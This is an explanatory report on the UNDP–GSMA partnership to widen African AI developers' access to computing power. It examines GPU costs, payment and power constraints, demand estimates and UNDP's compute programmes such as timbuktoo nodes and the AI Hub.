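# The UNDP–GSMA partnership on access to AI computing power in Africa

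## What UNDP and the GSMA agreed in October 2026

On Friday 2 October 2026, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators, signed a partnership to support artificial intelligence developed in Africa. Among other things, they agreed to give certain trial projects better access to compute, the processing power needed to build and run AI models. The fullest press account is Tanner's *GSMA partners with UNDP to boost Africa’s AI ecosystem*, which the trade site Developing Telecoms published the following Monday. UNDP (2026) announced the partnership on its website under the title *UNDP and GSMA partner to scale African-led AI innovation*.

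UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises governments and runs projects with them in 170 countries. The GSMA is a trade association that in 2021 brought together more than 750 mobile operators and almost 400 other companies, including handset makers, software firms and equipment suppliers (UNDP, 2021). It represents the industry on policy, works on technical compatibility between networks and organises the MWC trade fairs. It does not supply compute. Some operators own data centres, but an agreement signed by the GSMA does not give anyone access to them.

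### The computing terms

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and using or adjusting the model means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. That is why GPUs, which engineers first designed for drawing images, became the standard equipment for AI.

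Providers usually allocate and price compute by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU used for one hour. Eight GPUs running for a day make 192 GPU-hours, and so does one GPU running for eight days. Equal numbers of GPU-hours are not always interchangeable, so a developer needs to know which GPUs are included to judge an offer. A newer chip does more work in an hour than an older one, and the model also has to fit into the chip's memory. A model with seven billion internal values, at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes just to store, and training it in the usual way takes several times as much.

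According to a 2024 estimate in UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, about $1,000 a month buys roughly two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, a GPU that was already old at the time. That is about 60 GPU-hours a month at nearly $17 each, which is a steep price for one chip of that age, so the figure is better read as a rough indication than as a going rate.

Developers use this time for training, fine-tuning and inference. Training sets the model's internal values. The computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps a very large number of times. The work grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller dataset, such as text in one language, so it needs far fewer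 hours. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Each answer takes very little computing time, but the total grows with the number of users and requests.

These differences matter for any promise of "access to compute". A one-off grant of GPU-hours can cover all the work of adapting an existing model to Hausa, which needs GPU time only for a short period. But a telephone advice line for farmers needs GPU time every day it is open, so a grant covers only the first few weeks or months, and then somebody has to pay.

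### The five commitments

Tanner reports five undertakings, all in general terms. In the first, UNDP and the GSMA are to mobilise talent and expertise from their networks, which include UNDP's University Innovation Pods (UniPods), AI labs, universities and other partners. A UniPod is a workshop and start-up centre at a university. The one in Guinea, at the Higher Institute of Technology in Mamou, gives students and entrepreneurs a place to build prototypes and develop their projects, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Guinea Signs UNDP Agreement to Advance AI and Digital Innovation*. Both organisations are supposed to contribute, but UNDP will probably bring many of the developers because the UniPods belong to UNDP. It is unclear what mobilising them would involve; it could be paid work, a training course, a competition, or little more than a mailing list.

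The partners agreed to "improve access to compute infrastructure for priority AI pilots" through timbuktoo, UNDP's Africa-wide programme for start-ups and innovation. Since timbuktoo is a UNDP programme, UNDP seems likely to do the practical work. The GSMA's role is less clear. It might persuade operators to offer space in their data centres, or help negotiate a price with a cloud company, but this is guesswork.

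"Improve access" could mean that UNDP installs new GPUs, pays a start-up's cloud bill, moves a project up the queue for an existing machine, or introduces the developers to a seller who gives them a discount. These are worth very different amounts to recipients. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the pilots get compute free of charge, for how long, or whether they may use it for inference once they have real users.

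The "priority AI pilots" are trial projects, usually with a limited number of users. "Priority" implies that someone ranks the candidates, but the wording does not specify who or on what grounds. A government's language model and a student's app for spotting crop disease might both qualify, and they would need quite different machines.

The GSMA may have its own candidates for the computing power. In July 2026, it and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched ATLAS Umoja AI, a programme to build AI models across the continent (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). An important open question about the October agreement is whether the programme's projects will share a queue with UNDP's UniPod start-ups, in which case they may compete for the same GPU-hours.

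UNDP and the GSMA also agreed to use timbuktoo to connect African talent to real-world AI applications. The GSMA's usefulness is clearer here, because its members are large businesses with problems that software might solve, from customer service in many languages to fraud in mobile payments. Angela Wamola, the GSMA's head of Africa, described the partnership as a combination of the GSMA's "industry networks" and UNDP's "innovation platforms". An introduction to an operator can lead to a contract, to data for training a model, or to nothing beyond a meeting, and the partners have not committed to any particular outcome.

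The fourth undertaking is to support the deployment of locally developed AI. Wamola argued that the mobile industry can help such products reach people and businesses. This is plausible, because an operator already has subscribers, a way to reach them on cheap phones and a way to bill them, all of which a start-up would need years to acquire. However, the agreement is with the operators' association, the GSMA, which can recommend a service to its members, but only an operator can buy the service, host it or offer it to customers.

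Last, the partners are to identify pathways for long-term sustainability and scale. This is the weakest of the five commitments, since the partners could meet it by writing a document, but the compute commitment depends on it most. If a pilot receives six months of GPU time and attracts many users, its inference bill will be highest just as the support ends.

As Tanner reports them, none of the five commitments comes with a budget, a number of GPUs or GPU-hours, a list of countries, a timetable or a target. Such details may well be in the agreement itself or in later work plans, and partnerships of this kind often begin with a general text. UNDP does publish figures for some of its other AI work, however. Ten days after the signing, it reported on AI 10 Billion, an initiative with the African Development Bank. The two aim to bring together $1 billion a year over the next decade, starting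 with five countries and expanding to twenty by the end of 2027. These are ambitions that depend largely on other people's money, but anyone will be able to check at the end of 2027 how many countries the initiative has reached. There is so far no comparable public figure for the compute that UNDP and the GSMA are to provide.

### Whether compute was the priority

Some coverage gave compute more prominence. The headline of *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026), on the news site iAfrica, goes on to call compute access "the Stated Priority". Tanner instead uses "priority" to describe the AI pilots for which the partners want to improve access to compute. This specifies which projects will get compute, but does not rank compute above talent, deployment or long-term funding.

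Other descriptions of the partnership have a similar emphasis. Wamola said the goal was to connect local talent with opportunities to develop and deploy AI that serves Africa's priorities, including AI in African languages. UNDP's title refers to scaling African-led innovation. The summary in Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation* emphasizes African language models and turning early pilots into commercially viable services. It mentions "the resources needed" to create AI tools, but not compute.

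The GSMA's earlier work on African AI is consistent with this. When the GSMA and African operators began collaborating on African-language AI in October 2025, they listed compute as an area of work alongside data, talent and markets. Two months later, the GSMA (2025) drew up terms for outside organisations joining its African AI project, with compute as one of four workstreams. That workstream was to identify and address barriers to access, which is not the same as supplying machines. The terms also provided for participants to build and test pilots and show them at MWC Barcelona and other events, but all activities were planned only up to MWC Kigali 2026. The pilots would presumably need support from elsewhere after that, and the October 2026 partnership may be meant to provide some of it.

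Whitehead's reading has some basis, because compute is the most tangible item on the list and the only one a developer could receive by the hour and measure. It is reasonable to judge the partnership partly by how much compute arrives. But the partners presented compute as a means of getting African AI products built and into use, so they would have missed their stated goal if they delivered plenty of GPU-hours but no working services.

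### Earlier cooperation and the first two months

UNDP and the GSMA had worked together for at least five years before the signing, mostly at events. In March 2021 they announced an "Impact Partnership" for that year's MWC in Barcelona, under which UNDP hosted sessions on sustainable development and started a mentoring programme for start-ups led by women in the Arab States. The following February, the GSMA (2022) announced a continuation of the partnership, with a second round of mentoring and a call on mobile operators to adopt metrics for digital inclusion (roughly, who can get online) that the GSMA was defining with UNDP's support.

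In 2024, UNDP and the GSMA held a day of meetings in Barcelona for more than 70 ministers, regulators and officials (UNDP, *The Arab States Digital Day at the Mobile World Congress*, 2024). The meetings focused mainly on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that other online services depend on, such as digital identity and payments.

UNDP and the GSMA's work together on AI began with policy training. In February 2026 UNDP's Egypt office and the GSMA opened a two-day course in Cairo for senior officials and regulators, with participants also coming from Libya, Sudan, Tanzania and Jordan. GSMA experts taught the course and introduced a "Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap", which institutions can use to assess their readiness to adopt AI. The GSMA (2026) described the course as part of an existing memorandum of understanding with UNDP. It is unclear whether the October partnership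 extends that memorandum or is separate from it.

This record is mildly encouraging about the partners' ability to do what they announce. They planned to mentor 20 start-ups in the first round and reached 21, from 12 countries. But mentoring mostly takes experts' time and some organisation, which UNDP and the GSMA have. None of these earlier projects required them to buy, host or share out computing equipment, so the record is a poor guide to how they will manage the compute commitment.

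Little more has emerged in the weeks since the signing. A UNDP delegation worked on AI 10 Billion at the African Development Bank in Abidjan from 5 to 7 October, but UNDP's report of the visit does not describe any role for the GSMA in that initiative. At the start of December, UNDP brought young AI developers from South Africa, Rwanda, Malawi, Zambia and Togo to Johannesburg for a five-day workshop (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators From Five Countries to Johannesburg*). Its theme was "AI sovereignty", which broadly means a country's control over the AI it relies on. The workshop would fit the commitment to mobilise talent, whether or not the GSMA was involved. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the partners had chosen a priority pilot, named a supplier or allocated any GPU-hours.

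## Why African AI developers lack computing power

Most of the African data scientists on Zindi, a website that runs AI competitions, use an ordinary laptop or free computing time from Google. This finding is the source of the often-repeated claim that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. The finding comes from a November 2024 UNDP post by Celina Lee, a founder of Zindi, and Alexander Tsado, a co-founder of Alliance4ai, which promotes African AI.

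Lee and Tsado based the 5% figure on data about the computing use of 11,000 Zindi members, not on a survey. They found that 1% had GPUs in their own offices, which they could run for as long as they paid for the electricity. Another 4% paid for GPUs over the internet, typically with cloud credits or investors' money. Together, these groups made up about 550 people. The other 95% had laptops without GPUs or used Google Colab, a free service that limits how much each person can use it.

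Paying for compute is not quite the same as having enough of it. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) describes African AI practitioners as mostly students and young innovators, and a student entering a competition may manage well on Colab. Some of the 4% who pay could probably have used far more than they could afford. Lee and Tsado's post does not explain how they sorted members into groups or when they collected the data, and Zindi's members are not a random sample of African developers.

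*Africa’s AI moment*, a World Economic Forum article by Tsado and Miller, repeats the 5% figure but describes it as the share of "AI innovators" with reliable access to advanced compute. Consultancy.africa's *Infrastructure and investment gap a major hurdle to Africa’s AI revolution* (2026) also gives the figure, citing a report by Axum, an advisory firm that Miller co-founded. Both appear to repeat one analysis rather than report new measurements. The figure is decent evidence that few Zindi members pay for GPUs, but weak evidence of how much compute Africa as a whole lacks.

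Lee and Tsado also wrote that a start-up in a G7 country can adjust its model every 30 minutes during training, while an African one may wait up to six days. This 288-fold difference is presumably an extreme case, but developers improve a model mainly by trial and error, so a slow chip or a long queue leaves them with fewer attempts.

### Few GPUs nearby

A developer who needs more computing power than Colab provides is unlikely to find a GPU at a local university or data centre. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to GSMA's *MWC25 Kigali* (2025), which gives no source. Tsado and Miller credit the same comparison to the Africa Data Centres Association and the World Economic Forum. If the figures are right, Africa's capacity per person is less than one-eighteenth of the world average.

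The industry measures data centre capacity by the electricity the computers can draw. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics estimated that the whole continent has roughly 500 to 600 megawatts (Okonji, 2026, *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*). That total includes computers that process bank payments and store videos, and a full data centre may contain no GPUs. Tsado and Miller think Africa's share of the world's GPUs is far below 1%, which is plausible, though they do not give a specific figure.

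Africa's limited AI computing capacity is concentrated in a few countries. *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 projects announced between 2019 and 2025, worth $12.7 billion in total, and found them clustered in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. A developer in Togo or Malawi may have no suitable computing power in their own country. Even in South Africa, where several of the largest cloud companies have data centres, Manouan and colleagues found the newest GPUs scarce or their availability poorly documented. Older chips are not always an adequate substitute. For example, flash attention, which speeds up language models, relies on features that Nvidia's older designs lack.

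Yet Tsado and Miller also write that many African data-centre operators have under-used racks, the frames that hold the computers. This is probably because operators will not buy expensive GPUs without customers, and developers can't become paying customers until they have had GPUs to build something with. The World Bank similarly lists limited local demand among the deterrents to private investment in compute. More rack space alone would not help developers much, because someone would still have to pay for the chips and keep them in use.

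### Prices in dollars

A developer with no computing power available nearby can buy a GPU or rent one abroad, and both are usually priced in US dollars. If the naira loses half its value, a Lagos start-up that earns naira pays twice as many for the same GPU-hours. Manouan and colleagues point to repeated devaluations in Nigeria and Ghana, and to worse instability in Zimbabwe and Sudan. Cloud credits in dollars protect a developer from this until the credits run out.

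The best-known statistic on price is that a GPU costs 75% of GDP per person in Kenya. This figure is the price of a GPU divided by average income, so the same card at the same price has a higher percentage wherever people are poorer. It therefore doesn't support the claim in TelecomTV's *AI can support Africa’s socio-economic growth, finds GSMA report*, which reproduces a GSMA press release, that GPUs are "significantly more expensive" in Kenya than in high-income countries. GSMA's *What is holding back Generative AI in Africa* puts the relative cost in Kenya at 30 times that in Germany, but describes absolute costs as similar across regions. AI4D Africa's *AI in Africa* (2024), a summary of the research series from which the 75% comes, also attributes the problem to income rather than higher prices.

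It is less clear which GPU the researchers priced. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* identifies it as an Nvidia A100, citing the AI4D series, and adds figures of 22% for South Africa and 69% for Senegal. But Kenya's GDP per person is near $2,000, so 75% of it is about $1,500, and a new A100 costs several times as much. The South African and German percentages work out at roughly that sum too, which suggests that the researchers used a single world price.

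The $1,500 figure could be explained in at least two ways, though both are guesswork. It is about the price of a top gaming card at the time, which researchers on small budgets do use for AI, and about the cost of renting an A100 for a month at $2 an hour. Neither is the price of a data-centre GPU. Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000, according to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*, or about twenty times Kenya's GDP per person. The 75% figure therefore probably understates how far out of reach the best hardware is. It is also more relevant to a student than to a company with foreign investors, whose budget has little to do with average income.

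The claim that absolute costs are similar may also no longer be true, at least for GPUs rented inside Africa. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a newer chip than the A100, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa against a world average of $7.32, according to figures allAfrica reported from Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks cloud prices. Manouan and colleagues found specialist companies renting out H100s for even less, roughly $2 to $3 an hour, in December 2025. A developer who can use a machine anywhere might pay less than a quarter of the African price, so renting abroad is the sensible choice for many projects.

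### Paying the bill and getting hardware through customs

To rent computing power abroad, developers generally need an international bank card, because the large cloud companies ask for one. Manouan and colleagues cite a 2021 World Bank survey in which only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Far more people use mobile money, which lets them hold and send money through a phone account without a bank, but cloud companies barely support it, apart from some local ones such as ST Digital. The problem is somewhat smaller than the 4.2% suggests, since some providers take debit cards and an established company will usually have a bank account. But a student or a two-person start-up may have the money and still have no accepted way to pay, which can end the project.

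The lack of local payment options ought to be one of the cheaper obstacles to remove. AI4D Africa made accepting local payment platforms one of its four priorities for compute, alongside much costlier ones such as investing in local and regional infrastructure. Many GSMA members run mobile-money services, so the GSMA would be well placed to help, but none of the publicly reported commitments in its partnership with UNDP mentions payments.

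Even developers with a working payment card may not be able to get a GPU. Cloud companies limit how many advanced chips a new customer can use, and Manouan and colleagues write that requests for large numbers of H100s, especially from Africa, can lead to waiting lists or an approval process. Lee and Tsado write that African researchers using donated credits rarely get the newer GPUs and often have to wait until users in the United States have stopped work for the day.

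Developers who buy hardware avoid monthly cloud bills but have to deal with customs and the central bank. In Ethiopia, for example, the GSMA reports that high import taxes raise the price of equipment, while restrictions on foreign exchange limit access to cloud services. These restrictions are a separate problem from a weak currency, because a company may have enough birr, Ethiopia's currency, to pay its cloud bill at the official rate and still be unable to get the dollars. Small buyers also have less influence with suppliers. Tsado and Miller report steep prices and long delivery times for these buyers, because suppliers serve the largest cloud companies first.

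### Distant servers

A developer in Africa who manages to rent a GPU in Europe or North America has to use it from thousands of kilometres away, which adds delay. In a 2022 study that Manouan and colleagues cite, Babasanmi and Chavula found that a signal took a median of 74 to 84 milliseconds to travel from Africa to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud regions and back, compared with the usual 12 to 15 milliseconds in Europe and North America. A 2017 study that Manouan and colleagues also cite found that nearly half the traffic between African countries passed through exchange points outside the continent. New cables and data centres may have changed these figures since then.

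The round-trip delay matters for some jobs but makes almost no difference to training or fine-tuning, because the developer sends the data once and the GPU then runs for hours or days without further input. Uploading the data can be slow, but that depends on the connection's bandwidth rather than the delay. A thousand hours of uncompressed speech, recorded at a quality common in speech recognition, comes to about 115 gigabytes, which takes more than a day to upload at 10 megabits per second, and longer if the connection keeps dropping.

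Inference is more sensitive to delay than training is. An extra 60 or 70 milliseconds goes unnoticed in a written answer that takes several seconds to produce. In a spoken conversation, the phone and the server may exchange several messages before the user hears a reply, and the delays can add up to an awkward pause. Delays are longer than the median on the worst connections, and a farmer calling an advice line from a village probably has one of those. This is a good reason to put some GPUs for inference near their users, but not to insist on training models locally.

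Some African countries have laws that restrict the movement of certain data across their borders, as Manouan and colleagues describe. These laws can prevent a project that uses patients' records, for example, from using cheap GPUs abroad. The developer then has to find a machine at home, at whatever price the few local providers charge.

### Electricity

GPUs need a reliable power supply, but sub-Saharan African countries have 87 blackouts a year on average, against one in North America, according to Tony Blair Institute figures quoted by Brookings. According to Pulse Kenya's *Africa’s data center market is booming but exposing deep cracks* (2025), Nigeria's grid often supplies only a few hours of electricity a day, so its data centres depend heavily on diesel generators. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* quotes an official of the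 International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, who calls reliable electricity "the single most important constraint" on data-centre expansion in many emerging markets.

The quantity of power is also a problem for very large sites. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to 1,000 megawatts, in a country that produces about 3,000. By the figures of an adviser to Kenya's investment agency, the project would have taken about a third of the country's power, although the adviser told a conference it would have taken more than half. The project did not go ahead, allAfrica reported, and the adviser attributed this mainly to G42's request for government guarantees rather than to the power supply.

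Most towns with a grid connection can power a small installation. Rees puts the draw of a training GPU at over 1,200 watts, so a server with eight of them needs around 10 kilowatts plus cooling. The owner's main worry is power cuts, which stop a training run and lose everything since the last saved copy of the model. Developers can limit the loss by saving often, and batteries or a generator can keep the machine running through a short cut, but the equipment and fuel add to the cost of each GPU-hour.

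Electricity probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between African and world GPU rental prices, though Rees attributes the high African price to both limited supply and expensive energy. Even at a steep 50 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 1,200-watt GPU uses about 60 cents of electricity an hour, or $1.20 if cooling doubles the consumption, while the price gap is more than $6 an hour. Scarce chips, costly loans and idle hours seem likelier to account for most of the gap.

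Electricity supply can also improve. South Africa helped end its scheduled power cuts by allowing companies to buy power directly from private generators, according to Semafor's *Africa’s data center growth needs power sector overhaul*. Kenya and Nigeria have started similar reforms, but these will take time to have an effect.

### US export rules

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so the US government can restrict their export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier had 18 close allies, none of them African. According to Manouan and colleagues, the rule placed most African countries in the second or third tier, which would have limited their imports of advanced chips.

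Those limits never came into force. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was withdrawing the rule. Articles that still describe African countries as "Tier 2" are out of date.

The withdrawal removed the tiers but left in place the controls that the United States had introduced in 2022 and tightened in 2023, which require licences to ship advanced chips to certain countries, some of them in Africa. The United States has continued to change its chip policy since. A buyer in late 2026 therefore needs to check the current licence requirement for the exact chip and destination, and anyone planning an installation over several years has to allow for that requirement changing. It is unclear how often the rules delay African orders. For most start-ups they are probably a minor obstacle compared with price, because they apply mainly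 to shipping chips, and a developer can rent a GPU in Europe without shipping one.

### The estimate of seven million GPU-hours

Tsado and Miller estimate Africa's unmet demand for AI training at 7 million GPU-hours over three years. Manouan and colleagues trace the estimate to interim findings from the Africa Green Compute Coalition. UNDP leads the coalition as part of its AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a programme to connect African AI ventures with computing power and partners. Neither article explains how the coalition calculated the figure. Tsado is also one of the two people behind the 5% figure, so the two best-known numbers on Africa's compute shortage are not fully independent.

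Supplying 7 million GPU-hours over three years, or 26,280 hours, would take about 266 GPUs running continuously. No installation keeps its GPUs busy all the time, and at 60% use the number needed would rise to about 444. Shared equally among the 11,000 people in Zindi's data, 7 million GPU-hours would give each person around four hours a week.

Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs across the continent. That many GPUs could in theory meet all of the estimated three-year demand in 24 days. Either the estimate is much too low, or Cassava expects most of its business to come from customers and uses that the estimate leaves out, and both may well be true.

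The estimate covers researchers, start-ups and small and medium-sized businesses. It does not appear to include governments, banks or mobile operators, which could be much larger customers. The published accounts don't specify the type of GPU or a price. Without a price, "unmet demand" is hard to interpret, because many more people would use a free GPU than would pay $13.55 an hour for one. The coalition also presents the demand as a $150 million investment opportunity, which comes to about $21 per GPU-hour. That is much higher than any of the rental prices above, so the money presumably covers more than three years of GPU time.

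The estimate of 7 million GPU-hours covers only training, and its largest omission is inference. A popular service that needed one eight-GPU server running day and night to answer its users would use about 210,000 GPU-hours over three years. Thirty-three such services would use about as much as the whole training estimate. The official quoted in The Guardian Nigeria expects inference to be Africa's more immediate opportunity, in uses such as automated finance and local-language services.

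## How UNDP provides computing power

UNDP gives African developers access to GPUs in two ways. Its start-up programme, timbuktoo, is setting up small machines in Africa. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which UNDP runs with the Italian government, arranges time on other organisations' machines: a supercomputer in Bologna and the clouds of Microsoft and Amazon. The GSMA agreement names timbuktoo, but UNDP has published much less about timbuktoo's machines than about those offered through the AI Hub.

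### timbuktoo and the UniPods

UNDP's Africa bureau set up timbuktoo to help young founders turn ideas into businesses, and computing power is a recent addition. UNDP hopes to raise $1 billion for the programme over ten years to support 10,000 start-ups, help more than 1,000 of them expand and affect 100 million lives, according to Ranjan (2024), in *UNDP and Kenya Launch GreenTech Hub Accelerator to Boost African Energy Startups*. The University of Rwanda's *UNIPOD Background* gives the same sum but a goal of 50 million improved livelihoods. UNDP's recent announcements about UniPods and compute do not give the amount raised so far, so the $1 billion is a target, not a budget the GSMA's pilots can draw on.

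The programme has eight hubs, each for one industry, such as financial technology, farming or the creative economy. The hub for green technology is at Konza Technopolis, a new city that Kenya is building for technology companies, and its accelerator takes applications from all 54 African countries. The UniPods send students and young founders from public universities to the hubs.

UNDP (2024) counted 13 UniPods in March 2024, many of them in small or poor countries such as Lesotho, Liberia and South Sudan. The fifteenth opened at the University of Johannesburg in November 2025, according to UNDP (2025). UniPods have since opened in Addis Ababa and Lagos, bringing the total to at least 17. The total could be as high as 23, because Nigeria set up seven in the 18 months to May 2026 and it is unclear whether the count of fifteen included any of them.

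The Johannesburg UniPod has AI and robotics labs, 3D printers, space for new businesses, and advisers on investment and patents. Its first group of 28 people was working on fashion, education, fish farming and the prevention of gender-based violence, as well as on AI. One member, Nobuhle Mbuyisa, is developing an app that connects informal mechanics with customers. Such an app needs ordinary web hosting rather than a GPU, and a fish farmer may get more use out of a 3D printer. UniPods are therefore not necessarily places to train AI models, and their locations don't show where UNDP has GPUs.

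Two of the newer UniPods specialise in AI. The Ethiopian AI UniPod opened in February 2026 at the headquarters of the government's AI institute, and Addis Ababa University supplies students and teaching staff. According to UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (2026), it has "high-performance computing systems", a term that can cover anything from one server to a room full of them. UNDP paid for the computers, software, furniture and training. *Ethiopia's AI UniPod Completes First Startup Bootcamp, Focused on MVP-Stage Ventures* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UniPod's partners finished a two-week bootcamp there in August for start-ups with a first, basic version of a product. The building is therefore in use, but it is unclear how much the start-ups used the computers.

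The AI UniPod at the University of Lagos opened on 7 April 2026, according to Channels TV's *UNDP’s University Innovation Programme Takes Off With AI UniPod At UNILAG* (2026). *Transforming Tertiary Education for Economic Growth* (Chanda-Ginsberg and Oresanya, 2026) describes the UniPod as the flagship of the Nigerian network and mentions teams working on healthcare, finance and energy. It praises the UniPod's infrastructure but does not list any equipment.

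In January 2026 Africell, a mobile operator with networks in four African countries, agreed to supply the UniPods in Sierra Leone and The Gambia with high-speed internet, portable 4G routers, and connected sensors and other small devices (UNDP, 2026). Its charitable foundation will also contribute courses in robotics, business and digital skills. The agreement doesn't include compute, but a student with a good connection can at least use Colab or a rented GPU abroad. The deal is the nearest thing to a precedent for what the GSMA's members might give under the October partnership, and it suggests that operators will more readily offer what they already sell.

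### The AI Compute Nodes

In December 2025, UNDP wrote in *Africa’s AI Moment: Build the Infrastructure, Own the Future* that it was setting up its own "timbuktoo AI Compute Nodes" in several places. The nodes were meant to give local start-ups, universities and creators a place to learn and experiment, and enough GPU capacity to train and test models without paying for a foreign cloud. From 2026, UNDP planned to train the IT staff of partner organisations and UniPods. It planned to add vocational courses later for the electricians and technicians who install such equipment, because companies currently bring most of this labour in from abroad.

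The article does not give the type or number of GPUs in a node, which determine nearly everything a node can do. With a single gaming card, a student could fine-tune a small model. A server with eight data-centre GPUs could adapt a fairly large one in a few days. Training a large language model from scratch takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks, more than anything that could reasonably be called a node. The phrase "train and test" also does not cover running models for the public. A node might run a pilot with a few hundred users, but there is no sign that UNDP intends the nodes to host finished services.

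UNDP has not announced where the nodes are or who hosts them. The same article describes solar-hybrid systems, which combine solar panels with another source of power, as supporting "resilient compute capability" and other digital services in Kenya, Rwanda, Malawi, South Africa, Togo and Zambia. UNDP paid for these systems between 2020 and 2024 as part of a $4.5 million clean-energy programme. The December 2026 workshop on AI sovereignty that Whitehead reported drew its participants from all of these countries except Kenya. By October 2026 UNDP had also published a study of six country-hosted compute deployments in Africa. The six countries with solar-hybrid systems are a reasonable guess for the first nodes because UNDP already had reliable power there. The computers in the Ethiopian UniPod may also be a node, though UNDP does not call them one, or they may be a separate purchase.

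UNDP designed the nodes to run on renewable energy "when available", so they presumably use the grid or a generator the rest of the time. An eight-GPU server drawing 10 kilowatts around the clock uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day. In a sunny place, one kilowatt of solar panels produces around 5 kilowatt-hours a day, so the server would need nearly 50 kilowatts of panels, more for cooling, and batteries for the night. A host without large batteries could run training jobs during the day, save the model at dusk and resume in the morning. This would work well enough for training, but it would cut the available hours by at least half.

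UNDP has also not publicly announced how developers can apply for time on a node, what it costs or how the hours will be shared. On most shared GPU machines, users submit jobs to a scheduling program, which queues them and starts each one when enough GPUs are free. The host decides how many hours each user may have and whose jobs go first. These decisions matter a good deal on a small machine, because a team that trains on all eight GPUs of a server for a week uses 1,344 GPU-hours and leaves none for anyone else in that time. If the GSMA's "priority AI pilots" use the nodes, their priority may leave fewer hours for the students and start-ups that UNDP said it was building the nodes for.

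### The $600,000 saving

UNDP claims that the nodes "will reduce operational costs by up to $600,000 a year". The article does not specify whose costs these are, what UNDP compared them with, or whether the figure is for one node or all of them.

The claim follows the remark about costly external clouds, so it probably means that users will save this much in rent. How large a node this implies depends on what users would otherwise pay. UNDP's 2024 estimate works out at nearly $17 an hour for an A100. At that price, $600,000 pays for about 36,000 GPU-hours, or roughly four GPUs running all year. At $13.55, the African price for an H100 in May 2026, it pays for five GPUs, and at the $2 to $3 an hour that specialist companies charge, it pays for between 23 and 34. One busy eight-GPU server could therefore save users $600,000 if they would otherwise rent at the higher prices, but not if they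 would otherwise rent from the specialist companies.

Even then, the sum would be the value of the hours, not a net saving, because someone has to buy the server and pay for electricity, repairs and at least one competent administrator. Eight of the most expensive chips alone cost up to $320,000. Most of the intended users also have no cloud bill to reduce. A student who moves from Colab to a node gets a better machine, but nobody's operating costs fall.

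The saving may instead be on electricity. The article goes on to mention "green compute", and the solar systems are the only investment for which it gives a price. If the whole $4.5 million clean-energy programme saved $600,000 a year in grid power and diesel, it would pay for itself in seven and a half years, which is normal for solar power. The nodes alone could hardly save that much, since $600,000 would power about 57 large GPUs for a year at 50 cents a kilowatt-hour, with cooling doubling the consumption. This reading is only a guess, and it fits the numbers better than the article's wording. Without knowing the baseline, a developer cannot use the figure to estimate what a node would save.

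### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

The G7 leaders endorsed the AI Hub at their 2024 summit in Italy, and it opened in Rome in June 2025. Italy's industry ministry and UNDP lead it jointly as part of the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme for cooperation with Africa. The Hub works only on AI, while timbuktoo helps start-ups of all kinds. Much of the Hub's work is finding companies and public bodies that can offer computing time, money or other help, and connecting them with African developers.

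The Hub supports the supply of compute as well as its use. Its Infrastructure Builder Programme is for organisations that want to build computing facilities in Africa, and its partners include the governments of Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Kenya, according to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025). The Africa Green Compute Coalition, which produced the estimate of 7 million GPU-hours of unmet demand, argues for investment in such facilities. UNDP runs the coalition with Alliance4ai, Axum, the Kenyan company Kytabu and CINECA, the Italian university consortium that operates the Leonardo supercomputer.

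At the launch, the coalition presented a report that puts Africa's "compute investment gap" at $30 billion, 200 times the $150 million opportunity that the coalition attached to its 7 million hours. The larger figure presumably also covers data centres, power and demand from governments and big companies. A start-up cannot tell from either figure when it will get a GPU. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, UNDP says cautiously that it aims to explore models for shared resources and for computing services at subsidised rates.

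### From application to GPU

Start-ups got computing time from the Hub through its Compute Accelerator, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The programme was open to entrepreneurs, companies and research teams from 14 countries: Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritania, Morocco, Mozambique, the Republic of the Congo, Senegal, Tanzania and Tunisia. Applications closed on 1 September 2025. Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators* lists health, agriculture, education, climate, finance and governance as the preferred fields.

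These were the Mattei Plan's partner countries in Africa, so Italian foreign policy largely determined who could apply. UNDP has announced timbuktoo UniPods in at least 17 countries, but only two of these, Ethiopia and Mauritania, were among the 14. A team at a UniPod in Nigeria, Rwanda or South Africa could not have applied. The Hub has since expanded to 18 partner countries, so the overlap may be larger in future rounds.

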